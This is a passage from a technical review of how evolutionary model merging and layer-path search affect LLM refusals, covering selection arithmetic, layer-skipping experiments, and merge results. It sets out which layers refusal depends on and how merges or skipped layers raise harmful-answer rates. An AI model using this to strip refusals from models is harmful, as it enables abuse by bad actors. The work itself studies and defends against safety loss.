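change in mean safety = Cov(w, S) / mean(w)

The covariance is negative if the recipes with above-average weight tend to have below-average safety. An invented example shows the calculation for a batch of four recipes, of which the search keeps the two most capable.

| Recipe | Capability | Safety (S) | Weight (w) | w × S |
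|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 53 | 78 | 1 | 78 |
| C | 54 | 66 | 1 | 66 |
| D | 51 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 52.5 | 79.75 | 0.5 | 36 |

The covariance is 36 − 0.5 × 79.75 = −3.875. Dividing by the mean weight of 0.5 gives −7.75, so mean safety falls from 79.75 to 72. Mean capability rises from 52.5 to 53.5. The search had no instruction to prefer unsafe models and did not use the safety scores.

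Stricter selection makes the safety score fall further. At the end of a search, the developer usually keeps only the recipe with the highest fitness. Here that is C, whose safety score of 66 is 13.75 points below the batch average.

When a search scores only capability, its effect on safety depends on how the two are related among the candidates. In a straight line fitted to the four invented recipes, safety falls 7.9 points for each point of capability gained. Two real parents differed by a similar ratio, 7.6 to 1. MAmmoTH was 3.5 points more accurate than Mistral on science and mathematics but scored 26.7 points lower on alignment. Between LLaMA and OpenBioLLM, the ratio was 17 to 1. If merges between these parents follow the same pattern, a small gain in accuracy can come with a large loss of refusals. They may not follow it, because the best merges were more accurate than either parent.

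### When selection helps, hurts or does nothing

A negative covariance, as in the example, is most likely when the parent with the useful knowledge also refuses least. Hammoud and colleagues' first two pools were like this. Recipes that take more from that expert should then produce models that score higher on the domain test and refuse fewer harmful prompts, at least until the expert's share becomes too large.

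The covariance can also be positive. If the safety scores in the example were in the opposite order, with 90 for the most capable recipe and 66 for the least, keeping the two most capable would raise mean safety by 7.75 points, to 87.5. This could happen if bad recipes make a model lose both knowledge and refusals, since selecting for accuracy would then remove the damaged models.

Whether a capability-only search favours models that refuse more or less can depend on which test the developer picks, even with the same parents and algorithm. Among the three parents in Hammoud and colleagues' largest pool, MAmmoTH was the least safe, and it scored highest on ARC (57.2%) and lowest on WinoGrande (70.6%). If merges scored like their parents on each test, a search scored only on ARC would tend to favour MAmmoTH, the parent that refuses least, while one scored only on WinoGrande would tend to avoid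 it.

If the covariance is near zero, selecting for capability has little systematic effect on safety. An experiment by Suzuki and colleagues illustrates this, although it used fine-tuning rather than merging. They trained a Japanese model with 13 billion weights on general instructions, either alone or with varying amounts of safety data. GPT-4 graded the five versions for usefulness on a ten-point scale and for harmful answers to 336 sensitive questions. Usefulness stayed between 3.64 and 3.84, while the share of harmful answers ranged from 15.3% to 44.5%. The most useful version gave 27.4% harmful answers, close to the average of 28.9% for all five. Usefulness scores alone would have been a poor way to find the safest version or avoid the least safe one.

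The size of the shift also depends on how much the candidates differ in safety. If every recipe in a batch scores between 95 and 98, selection cannot bring the average below 95. Keeping half of a batch can move the average by at most one standard deviation of its safety scores, while keeping one recipe in nine can move it by up to 2.8 standard deviations. Parents with very different refusal rates can produce candidates that vary widely in safety, so selection can shift the average further. This is one reason to measure every parent's safety before a search begins, as Hammoud and colleagues recommend for any merge.

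### Drift among equally good recipes

Even when covariance is zero on average, safety can change by chance in a particular search. Biologists call such random change drift. Suppose the four invented recipes had all scored 53 on capability. The search would have to choose two at random, and the six possible pairs have average safety scores from 72 to 87.5. Their overall average is 79.75, so there is no tendency in either direction, but a single run could still end nearly eight points above or below that average.

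In real searches, many recipes score almost the same. With about 1,000 test problems, recipes whose true accuracies differ by a percentage point will often be ranked in the wrong order by chance. This noise weakens the link between capability and selection, which reduces any systematic effect on safety and makes the selected merge's safety depend more on chance.

An experiment by Akiba and colleagues shows that a capability score may reveal little about which models went into a merge. They repeated their Japanese mathematics search after adding parents unrelated to Japanese or mathematics, such as models for other languages and for biomedicine. The merge scored 50.0 without these parents and 46.8, 46.8 and 48.4 with one, two and four of them, all within the margin of error of the original score. The score dropped clearly only when they added eight, to 40.8.

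Akiba and colleagues took this as a sign that the method tolerates a poor choice of parents, which is useful for capability but less reassuring for safety. If one of the extra parents had rarely refused harmful requests, selecting merges by their mathematics score might not have excluded it. The experiment did not measure refusals, so this is only a possibility.

### Selection across many merges

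The same arithmetic applies when people choose which published models to merge next. Song and Zheng note that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores. Akiba and colleagues describe Maxime Labonne's Automerger experiment, which picks two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merges them with SLERP or DARE-TIES. Merges that score well enough enter the ranking and can be merged again later.

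Akiba and colleagues predict that repeatedly merging models chosen by leaderboard rank will produce models that overfit the leaderboard's tests. Labonne's stated aim was mainly to collect data about merging, and he didn't claim that the models would be better. But the procedure works as a slow evolutionary search that selects for leaderboard rank. If the higher-ranked models in the pool tend to refuse less, each round of selection will lower average safety a little, and the losses can add up over many rounds. If they tend to refuse more, average safety will rise instead. Finding out which is happening requires safety scores for the ranked models, which capability tests don't provide.

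### What the equation leaves out

The formula above covers only the choice among existing candidates. Price's full equation has a second term for the difference between the selected members and their offspring:

change in mean safety = Cov(w, S)/mean(w) + mean(w × ΔS)/mean(w)

where ΔS is the safety score of a recipe's offspring minus that of the recipe itself. If a search simply copied the recipes it kept, ΔS would be zero and the second term would vanish. CMA-ES averages them instead, and the safety of the averaged recipe need not be the average of the safety scores. Recipes B and C in the example have a mean safety of 72, but a recipe halfway between them could score 60 or 80. The only way to find out is to build the model and test it.

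Hammoud and colleagues' three-parent merge shows that this second term can be large. The three parents, treated as the first generation, scored 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0. Selection among them could not bring the average below 65.0, however strongly the search favoured the least safe parent. The evolved TIES merge scored 49.1, so at least 15.9 points of the fall must have come from combining the weights.

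## Searching over layers instead of weights

A language model passes each token through a sequence of layers. Each layer updates the model's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, which then goes to the next layer. Akiba and colleagues automated layer stacking with a layer-path search, which looks for the best sequence of layers from several parent models. They call this merging in "data flow space".

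In principle, stacked parents don't have to share a base model, so a developer has more parents to choose from. But the path through their layers can be longer than either parent, which makes the merge larger. Stacking layers from models with 7 billion weights gave merges with 10 billion, which need more computation for every answer.

### How the search builds a path

Suppose each step of the path can use any layer of either parent or do nothing. If each parent has 32 layers, each step has 65 options, so there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths of 60 steps, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸. In early trials, repeating or shuffling layers often made the model worse, which suggested that many of these paths are useless.

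Akiba and colleagues therefore fixed most of the order in advance. They placed the 32 layers of parent A before the 32 of parent B, then put three copies of this sequence in a row. That gives 64 × 3 = 192 slots, each with a switch that includes or skips its layer. The number of possible paths falls to 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, still far too many to test one by one.

Here is a small invented case with three layers per parent and two repetitions.

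| Layer | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | on | on | off | off | on | off | off | off | on | off | off | off |

Every token then goes through A1, A2, B2 and A3. The path can return to parent A after parent B only because the row repeats.

In this path, layer B2 receives its input from A2, although it learned to take input from B1. To reduce the mismatch, the search multiplies the state by a scaling factor at each jump. The factors form a matrix W, where Wᵢⱼ applies to a jump from layer i to layer j. The factor stays at 1 between layers that were already neighbours in one parent, such as A1 and A2, so that any improvement comes from the new path and not from retuning a parent.

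CMA-ES, the algorithm that chose the mixing coefficients, also sets the switches and the scaling factors. It works with continuous values, so a slot is on when its value is above zero. With a 64 × 64 matrix of scaling factors, the search has more than 4,000 values to set, compared with six in the weight-mixing search.

Parent A supplies the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the embeddings, which convert tokens into internal states and back. Every path also starts with parent A's first layer and ends with its last. The search starts with all of parent A's layers switched on in the first repetition and every other layer off, so it begins from a working model and wastes less time on stacks that produce nonsense. The search can't swap the parents' roles, so the researchers had to run it separately for each order.

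The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates, or 12,800 in all. Akiba and colleagues scored the candidates on batches of 200 Japanese mathematics problems and used another 200 problems to pick the final model, so this search too selected only for capability.

### What the search found

The table gives accuracy on the 250 Japanese mathematics problems and the average score on nine general Japanese tests. The top four rows use parents with 7 billion weights, and the rest use parents with 13 billion.

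| Merge | Parent A | Parent B | Mathematics | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsearched stack | Abel and Shisa Gamma, order not given | | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| Layers | Abel | Shisa Gamma | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Weights | Three parents mixed | | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Weights, then layers | The weight merge | Shisa Gamma | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| Layers | ELYZA (Japanese) | MetaMath | 12.8 | 61.1 |
| Layers | MetaMath | ELYZA | 23.2 | 46.6 |
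| Weights | ELYZA and MetaMath mixed | | 31.2 | 59.7 |
| Weights, then layers | The weight merge | ELYZA | 34.0 | 60.4 |

Searching clearly improved the stack, which had solved no problems with a standard hand-written recipe. It is less certain that searching produced a better model than the parents. The layer merge of Abel and Shisa Gamma solved 16 more problems than Abel, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of this size, and Akiba and colleagues reported the best result from all the pairs and orders they tried. Adding a layer search to the weight merge solved eight more problems but lowered the general Japanese score by 4.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from mixing weights. A parallel experiment with a model that answers questions about images showed a similar pattern. The unsearched stack scored 7.3, layer search 16.8 and weight mixing 19.7, compared with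 14.3 for the parent that could read images.

Examples from the 13-billion-weight merge suggest how extra layers can help. On some problems, MetaMath reasoned correctly but in English, and the added Japanese layers shifted its output towards Japanese words. On others, it misunderstood the question, and the merged model made fewer such mistakes.

The order of the parents mattered a great deal. The merge scored 23.2 on mathematics with MetaMath as parent A and 12.8 with ELYZA as parent A. (The paper's text reverses these scores, but its table and its diagram of the winning path both support the order given here.) Parent A also seems to set the model's general character. In all three merges made by layer search alone, the general Japanese score ended within 3.3 points of parent A's and more than 12 points from parent B's. This is only a guess, but if refusals follow the same pattern, a developer's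 choice of parent A could affect safety more than anything the search does afterwards.

Without the scaling factors, the 13-billion-weight merge of weights and layers scored 26.4 instead of 34.0, lower than the weight merge it started from. Akiba and colleagues caution that such simple scaling fails if one parent has had much more fine-tuning than the other, which limits the stacking of unrelated models in practice.

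### The skipped layer

In the merge that starts with MetaMath, the winning path left out MetaMath's layer 30, about three quarters of the way through its 40 layers. When Akiba and colleagues removed only that layer from the original MetaMath, MetaMath's score rose from 8.0 to 10. They conclude that layer search works partly by finding layers whose operations are redundant or harmful for the task.

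The evidence for this is weak, since a gain of two points on 250 problems is only five more correct answers. The result still raises a safety question that weight mixing doesn't raise in the same form. "Harmful" here means lowering a mathematics score. The model might need a layer that contributes nothing to Japanese word problems to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, and a search that scores only mathematics could drop that layer. Nobody seems to have tested MetaMath's refusals with and without layer 30.

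Whether this is a realistic danger depends on how refusal is spread over the layers. Losing one layer should do little damage if every layer contributes a little, but if refusal depends mostly on a few layers, a path that misses them could lose most of the refusals at once.

### Which layers refusal depends on

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) traces the question back to several papers from 2024. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in the models they studied depended strongly on a single direction in the internal state, a particular pattern across its thousands of numbers. Erasing the pattern suppressed refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues pruned models layer by layer and identified "safety layers". Wei and colleagues found that about 3% of the weights were critical to safety. All three findings suggested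 that refusal is concentrated somewhere, but every layer reads and writes the internal state, so finding a direction in it doesn't show which layers can be removed without weakening refusal.

Zong and colleagues tested the layers more directly by transplanting weights. In each of two pairs of models with the same architecture, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into one without safety training. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token separately. Copying all the feed-forward weights restored between 4 and 27 refusals out of 30, depending on the models and the test, while copying all the attention weights restored between 0 and 10.

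They next divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that restored the most refusals. In all six runs, the first block chosen was layers 8–11, about a third of the way through models with 28 and 32 layers. The blocks' effects don't simply add up, since in five of the six runs adding another safety-trained block could lower the number of refusals.

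Another paper, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), places the important layers somewhat deeper. It identifies layers 12–22 of one model as the safety-relevant block and finds them a better target than layers 14–24 for reducing unnecessary refusals. The two papers used different models and methods, so the disagreement is no surprise, but it means a developer can't protect a fixed range of layers and assume the model will still refuse harmful requests.

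Tests on a merged model suggest that safety is spread more widely across layers. In *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe Sparse Complementary Fusion, a weight-mixing method that copies a small, selected share of one parent's weights into the other. They took a model merged this way, restored one layer at a time to the base model's weights and reran three safety benchmarks. Restoring a layer usually lowered the safety scores, much more for some layers than others, but restoring a few layers raised them. They conclude that many layers contribute to the merged model's safety. They attribute the few improvements to noise or irrelevant changes, though noise could also explain some of the small drops. Replacing a layer with another version of itself is a much milder change than removing it from the path.

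Having several routes to a refusal may not protect a model that loses a layer. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found several small sets of feed-forward neurons in the same model that could each produce refusals on their own. Each set had less than 1% of the parameters, and separately extracted sets shared only about 26% of their neurons. But switching off a single set in models without safety training cut refusals of harmful requests to below 1%. In Llama-3-8B, it raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 48% to 91%, far more than switching off the same number of random neurons did. The other sets evidently didn't make up for the loss, perhaps because the sets depend on the neurons they share.

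### What happens when a model skips layers

The closest measurements to the effect of dropping a layer come from research on saving computation, where some models decide for each token which layers to run. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested two such models based on Llama with harmful requests from WildJailbreak, which includes disguised ones. The ordinary model gave harmful answers to 8.33% of the requests. FlexiDepth, which can skip whole layers in the second half of the network, did so for 41.67%, and DiffSkip, which skips only feed-forward parts, for 31.25%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 96 requests. If that was the number, harmful answers rose from 8 with the ordinary model to 40 with FlexiDepth, an increase far too large to be chance.

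Li and Harris also report that such models can lose much of their safety while keeping their performance on conventional tasks, so a search that scores only capability would miss the loss.

When Li and Harris restored skipped layers one at a time, some made harmful answers rarer and others made them more common. They could detect harmful intent in the model's state at intermediate layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could still determine whether the answer was safe. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, if the path leaves out the processing that turns this representation into a refusal. This makes MetaMath's layer 30 harder to dismiss, even though it is deeper than the blocks the transplant experiments identified.

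Unlike token-by-token skipping, a merge sends every token along the same path. Li and Harris's comparison includes two methods that are closer to a merge in this way, ShortGPT and LaCo, which permanently shorten Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32 layers to 24. ShortGPT deletes layers and LaCo combines them. The full model's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak was 8.33%. Li and Harris's own system, SafeDepth, had the lowest rate among all the shortened and skipping versions, at 30.21%, so the rates for ShortGPT and LaCo must have been at least that high. However, removing a quarter of the layers is a far bigger change than dropping one.

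SafeDepth learns which layers to skip based partly on whether complete answers were safe. It gave fewer harmful answers than FlexiDepth on all five tests of harmful requests while doing less computation, and it solved slightly more mathematics problems (66.64% against 65.66%). The loss of refusals from skipping layers can therefore be reduced, although SafeDepth still did much worse than the full model on WildJailbreak.

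A merged path can also repeat layers, up to three times in Akiba and colleagues' search. The closest evidence comes from models trained to run the same layers in a loop. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) tested one such model, Ouro-1.4B. A measure taken from the model's state after one loop ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 96% of the time, compared with 98% after all the loops. But the direction that produces refusals had not yet settled after one loop. Adding it back by hand at that point partly restored refusals in a related model. This matches Li and Harris's finding that recognition comes earlier than refusal. These results don't show what repeating a layer would do in an ordinary model, which never learned to use the extra pass.

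### Tests of stacked models

There is no known published safety test of a merge made by layer-path search, so the effect of such a search on refusals is unmeasured. Some evidence exists for simple layer stacks built without a search.

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, joined the lower layers of an aligned model to the upper layers of its base model. They tried every possible split in 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5, which gave 58 merged models. They wanted more varied writing and measured only the variety and quality of the output. They warn that the merged models may not keep the aligned model's safety, because the upper layers come from the unaligned base model, and they advise users to test for safety.

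Some of Zong and colleagues' transplants amount to such a test. Besides copying feed-forward and attention weights separately, they copied both together for half of the layers. The result is essentially a stack in which half the layers come from the safety-trained parent, half come from the parent without safety training, and every layer keeps its usual place. They used only prompts that the safety-trained parent refused and the other parent answered, so the parents score 30 and 0 by design.

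| Safety-trained parent | Half taken from it | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | First | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | Second | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Llama fine-tuned for safety | First | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama fine-tuned for safety | Second | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Every stack lost at least 12 of its 30 refusals, and most lost about two thirds or more. In the Llama pair, almost all the surviving refusals depended on the first half, but in the RealSafe pair the second half preserved as many or more. In all six comparisons, the two halves together account for fewer than 30 refusals, so some prompts were refused only when both halves came from the safety-trained parent. With 30 prompts per test the counts are rough, but the overall loss is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

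These results make it likely that a layer-searched merge can lose refusals when one of its parents refuses much less than the other. They don't show that searching for a merge that does well at mathematics makes the loss worse. The layers needed for refusal may also be useful for mathematics, in which case the search would tend to keep them. The search also starts from a complete copy of parent A, and in the best 7-billion-weight merge, the early part of the path still contained every layer of parent A except the last. But even keeping all of parent A's layers wouldn't guarantee that the merge refuses as parent A does, because the layers added from parent B can alter the answer afterwards.

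A simple experiment would show whether the danger suggested by layer 30 is real. Researchers could take a safety-trained model with 32 layers, make 32 copies that are each missing a different layer, and test every copy on mathematics and harmful requests. If the layers that can be removed without lowering the mathematics score are often the ones required for refusals, a search that scores only mathematics will tend to remove refusals.

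## Whether a searched merge behaves as any parent would

A developer who has tested every parent for safety may hope that those tests also cover the merge. Whether they do depends on what it means for a merge to behave like its parents, which could be any of three claims. The answer claim is that, on every input, the merge answers as at least one parent would. The score claim is that the merge's average on a test lies between its parents' lowest and highest averages. The agreement claim is that wherever all the parents behave the same way, the merge does too.

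An invented example with four harmful prompts shows how the claims come apart.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | refuses | refuses | refuses | complies | 75% |
| Parent B | refuses | refuses | complies | refuses | 75% |
| Merge X | refuses | refuses | complies | complies | 50% |
| Merge Y | complies | refuses | refuses | refuses | 75% |
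| Merge Z | refuses | refuses | gives half the instructions | refuses | 75% |

Merge X matches one parent or the other on every prompt and keeps both of the refusals they share. But on prompts 3 and 4 it matches whichever parent complies, so it scores lower than either parent and the score claim fails. Merge Y has the same score as its parents, but it complies with prompt 1, which both of them refuse, so the answer and agreement claims fail. Merge Z keeps the shared refusals and has the same score as its parents, but neither parent would give its reply to prompt 3, so only the answer claim fails.

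The answer claim implies the agreement claim, because when all the parents give the same answer, a merge that matches any of them gives that answer too. The two claims are equivalent when a test marks replies only as safe or unsafe. If the parents disagree on a prompt, at least one reply is marked safe and another unsafe, so the merge can differ from every parent only on prompts where they all agree.

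### Answers that no parent gave

The Japanese mathematics merges did not always answer as one of their parents would. Akiba and colleagues published an answer sheet that marks which of the 250 test problems each model solved. On the first 15 problems, the merges mostly solved and missed the same ones as their parents. Among problems 20 to 30, they solved several that none of the three parents solved.

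The total scores alone would not have proved that the merge solved problems all three parents had failed. The parents solved 75, 46 and 24 problems, which could be as many as 145 different ones, and the weight-mixing merge solved 130. For the larger parents, the totals are enough. ELYZA, the Japanese parent, solved 33 of the 250 problems and MetaMath solved 20, so together they solved at most 53. Their weight-mixing merge solved 78, including at least 25 that both parents had failed.

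A mathematics parent may have solved some of these problems but answered in English, which did not count as correct. Akiba and colleagues also give examples of their merges correctly answering questions that require both arithmetic and knowledge of Japanese culture. In such cases, each ability comes from a parent and only the combination is new.

A new combination can still matter for safety. Suppose one parent has the knowledge to make a dangerous substance but refuses to explain how, while another complies but gets the chemistry wrong. Neither gives a usable answer, but a merge that combined the first parent's knowledge with the second's compliance would. This is a conjecture based on the mathematics results. Testing it would require checking whether harmful answers are correct, which a safe-or-unsafe label does not record.

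Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Swarms*, counted the problems that a population of models could solve only after a search. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B on ten kinds of instruction data, added random mixtures of the resulting experts to make a swarm of 20, and let the swarm search for better weights using as few as 200 examples. Of the problems that every expert had failed at the start, between 36.0% and 53.5% were solved by at least one expert after the search, depending on the dataset, with an average of 44.8%.

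The figure describes the swarm, and the single model that the search returns may solve far fewer of these problems. The swarm also gets many attempts at each problem, and on a multiple-choice question a model that changes its guess will sometimes be right. The measure also counts only gains, whereas for refusals the losses are what matter. It would miss a problem that every expert solved before the search and none could solve afterwards.

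The same experiments suggest that a parent's score poorly predicts how well it will perform after a search. Of the models that finished as the best in their swarm, only 10.4% had started as the best, and 56.9% had started in the bottom half. If starting rank made no difference, these figures would be 5% and 50% for a swarm of 20. Feng and colleagues measured this on the tasks they were optimizing, so it may not apply to traits that the search doesn't optimize.

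### Traits that appear suddenly

A merge can also switch from one parent's behaviour to the other's after a tiny change in the recipe. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) mixed two 671-billion-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 writes out its reasoning and closes it with a special marker before giving the final answer, while V3-0324 does not use the marker. The researchers started every answer with the marker that opens the reasoning and counted how often the merge produced the closing marker.

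Merges with an R1 share of at least 50.4% usually produced the closing marker, and those with less generally did not. Answers also became much longer near an even mix. General reasoning ability, by contrast, improved gradually as R1's share rose, and none of the merges was broken.

The claim that a merge scores between its parents is true here but of little use. R1 almost always closes its reasoning and V3-0324 never does, so almost any frequency falls between the two. A developer who knew how both parents behave could not predict from that alone that the change happens at 50.4%, or that it happens abruptly.

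Klagges and colleagues ran no safety tests, so their results don't show whether refusals have a similar threshold. If they do, a search that scores only capability could easily select a merge on the unsafe side. Two recipes with R1 shares of 50% and 51% could fall on opposite sides of the threshold but have almost the same reasoning score, so the search would not favor the safer one.

### Scores outside the parents' range

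No theorem guarantees that a merge will score between its parents. The two-model bound given at the start limits how far the loss at the midpoint can exceed the average of the parents' losses, but it allows some excess. If the parents have equal losses, any excess makes the midpoint worse than both.

A merge can score outside the range between its parents' scores, in either direction. All three of the text merges that Akiba and colleagues made by layer search alone did so on the general Japanese tests. Two scored below both parents, by 3.3 and 2.1 points, and the third scored 0.9 points above both. The differences are small, but the search was not selecting for the abilities these tests measure.

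A safety score can also rise above the parents' range if the search optimizes it. Feng and colleagues optimized scores on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests how readily a model produces toxic text. The resulting model scored 95.6 out of 100 on new prompts, compared with 86.0 for the best starting expert.

Merging can also lower scores sharply. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* that some combinations of specialists lose most of their ability when merged, which they attribute to incompatible changes in the parents. For refusals, the clearest case is Hammoud and colleagues' evolved merge of three parents, which had an alignment score of 49.1, while its least safe parent scored 65.0.

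That result refutes the score claim but does not by itself refute the agreement claim. The three parents gave unsafe answers to 8.4%, 20.0% and 35.0% of the prompts. If no two of them failed on the same prompt, at least one parent failed on 63.4% of the prompts. The merge failed on 50.9%, so it could have behaved like merge X in the example, failing only on prompts where at least one parent also failed.

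The merge might have failed only on prompts that at least one parent also failed on, but this is unlikely. If the parents' failures were statistically independent, at least one parent would fail on about 52.4% of the prompts, and the merge, which failed on 50.9%, would have to fail on nearly all of those. Real failures probably overlap more than that, because some requests are less obviously harmful than others and every model is more likely to answer them. If the overlap is large enough that at least one parent fails on fewer than 50.9% of the prompts, the merge must have answered some that all three parents refused. Comparing the models' answers prompt by prompt would show whether it did.

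### The "safety floor" argument

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) argue in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that one kind of merge has a guaranteed minimum level of safety. They merge a pretrained base model with its instruct version, which the developer has trained further to follow instructions and behave safely. Instruct models tend to be overconfident, and mixing some of the base back in makes their confidence match their accuracy better. This could also weaken their safety training, but Hu and colleagues argue that the base is a "Safety Floor" and that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

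The argument has two parts. First, the publisher has already released the base, so anyone who wants a model without safety training can have one. Second, because the base is the less safe of the two models, a mixture of them should be no less safe than the base. The second part is the lower half of the score claim, and it needs evidence.

Hu and colleagues tested nine mixtures for each of two model pairs, raising the instruct model's share from 10% to 90%. The table shows results for some of these mixtures. A higher score means a safer model on ToxiGen, a test based on hate speech, but a less safe one on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

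| Models | Instruct share | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| | 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| | 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| | 100% (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% (base) | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| | 50% | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| | 90% | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| | 100% (instruct) | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The floor is only approximately right. All nine Qwen merges scored slightly below the base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges scored higher than both of their parents on hazardous knowledge, by up to 2.4 points over the higher-scoring parent. These differences are small, and because every merge answered the same questions, nine results in the same direction are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. Still, they don't support the word "inherently". Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the floor remains untested for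 refusals.

The drop near the instruct end is more worrying than the floor. When just 10% of the instruct model was replaced with the base, Gemma lost 28 points of its 43-point advantage over the base on ToxiGen, and Qwen lost all of its advantage. This resembles the sudden change in DeepSeek's reasoning marker. But Gemma's ability to follow instructions hardly changed. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the instruct model scored 77.1 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, while a merge with a 90% instruct share scored 76.2 and the base scored 19.4.

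That gap in IFEval scores also weakens the point about access. A base model is awkward to use because it often doesn't do what the user asks. A merge that follows instructions as well as the instruct model, but is much less safe, could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than either parent. The argument also compares the merge's safety with the base model's, but a developer choosing a model for the public would usually be choosing between the merge and the instruct model, so matching the base model's safety isn't very reassuring. Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety testing before anyone uses such a merge.

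With several parents, the base may no longer be the least safe model in the mixture. Ilharco and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 produced toxic text more than ten times as often as the model it came from, so a merge containing it could be less safe than the base and still fall within the parents' range. Hammoud and colleagues' score of 49.1 is well below even the least safe parent, so that parent does not set a lower bound either. Results for two models may also not extend to many for reasons unrelated to safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues prove in *Why Do More Experts Fail?* that each additional parent brings a smaller gain and that a merge can usefully combine only a limited number.

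The argument also assumes that the recipe is an average. Hu and colleagues kept the instruct model's coefficient between 0 and 1 because larger values ruined the model. As the coefficient rose from 1.1 to 2.0, the IFEval score fell from 75.4 to 10.3, and the score on the hardest problems in a mathematics test fell from 55.1 to 0.6. A search can find good recipes outside the averaging range, as it did for the Japanese mathematics merge, but the floor doesn't apply to those recipes. For example, a negative coefficient for the instruct model moves the merge away from the safety training and past the base model.

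Leaving the parents' range can sometimes help safety. Song and Zheng describe work in which continuing in the direction of alignment training, past the aligned model, sped up progress towards the desired safety properties.

### Parents with different kinds of safety training

The agreement claim sounds most plausible when every parent has had safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two such parents from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruct model. They trained one on CARES, a set of medical prompts, to grade the harmfulness of each request from 0 to 3, and the other on WildJailbreak to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two with equal weights by four standard methods, without search.

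| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merges kept nearly all of the refusals and almost none of the grading. A developer who knew only that each parent had passed a safety test on its own subject would not have expected this.

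The parents' task vectors are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011 (1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite), so direct conflict between them does not seem to be the cause. But in every layer, the refusing parent's changes were four to five times as large as the grading parent's, so equal coefficients did not give the parents equal influence. When two parents change a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps the direction of the larger change, which was the refusing parent's in 73.5% of those conflicts. Linear averaging halves both parents' changes, which may leave enough of the larger changes to preserve a behaviour but not enough of the smaller ones.

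The refusing parent had learned from about 262,000 examples and the grading parent from about 9,000, which probably explains much of the difference in the size of their changes. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The merged models still graded only 10.5% correctly with the linear average and SLERP, and 0.4% with TIES. DARE-TIES reversed the pattern, with 20.0% graded correctly but only 29.2% of jailbreaks refused. Choudhary and colleagues see these results as support for size as the cause, but they support only part of that explanation, since shrinking the larger changes did not restore grading under three of the four methods. The retrained parent was also worse at refusing by itself (77.0%), so the experiment changed both the size of the parent's changes and its ability to refuse.

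The grading scores may also understate how well the models recognized how harmful a request was. If the four grades were equally common, a model that picked one at random would be right about a quarter of the time. Scores below 1% suggest that the models often gave no grade at all, perhaps because they refused or replied in ordinary sentences.

These results don't strictly refute the agreement claim, because the parents shared neither skill. Each scored 0.8% on the other's test. The grading parent rarely refused jailbreaks, but it may have graded them instead of helping with them, since it had learned to grade prompts. Both parents did answer most benign prompts. The grading parent answered all of them and the refusing parent answered 73.8%, so both answered that 73.8%. The merges answered between 72.9% and 81.0%, roughly what the agreement claim predicts, although the averages can't show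 whether the merges answered the same prompts that both parents did.

The merges preserved less of what the parents shared internally. Choudhary and colleagues looked for the smallest set of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer's attention mechanism, that each model needed for its task. Both parents needed 46 of the same 104 heads. The TIES merge needed 24 of those 46, and each of the other merges needed 29. The researchers point out that different sets of heads can work equally well, so this comparison is only suggestive.

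The experiment used one small model, one pair of parents and equal merging coefficients. A search might find a better balance by giving the grading parent a larger coefficient, but only if its fitness function included the grading test.

### Parents that all refuse

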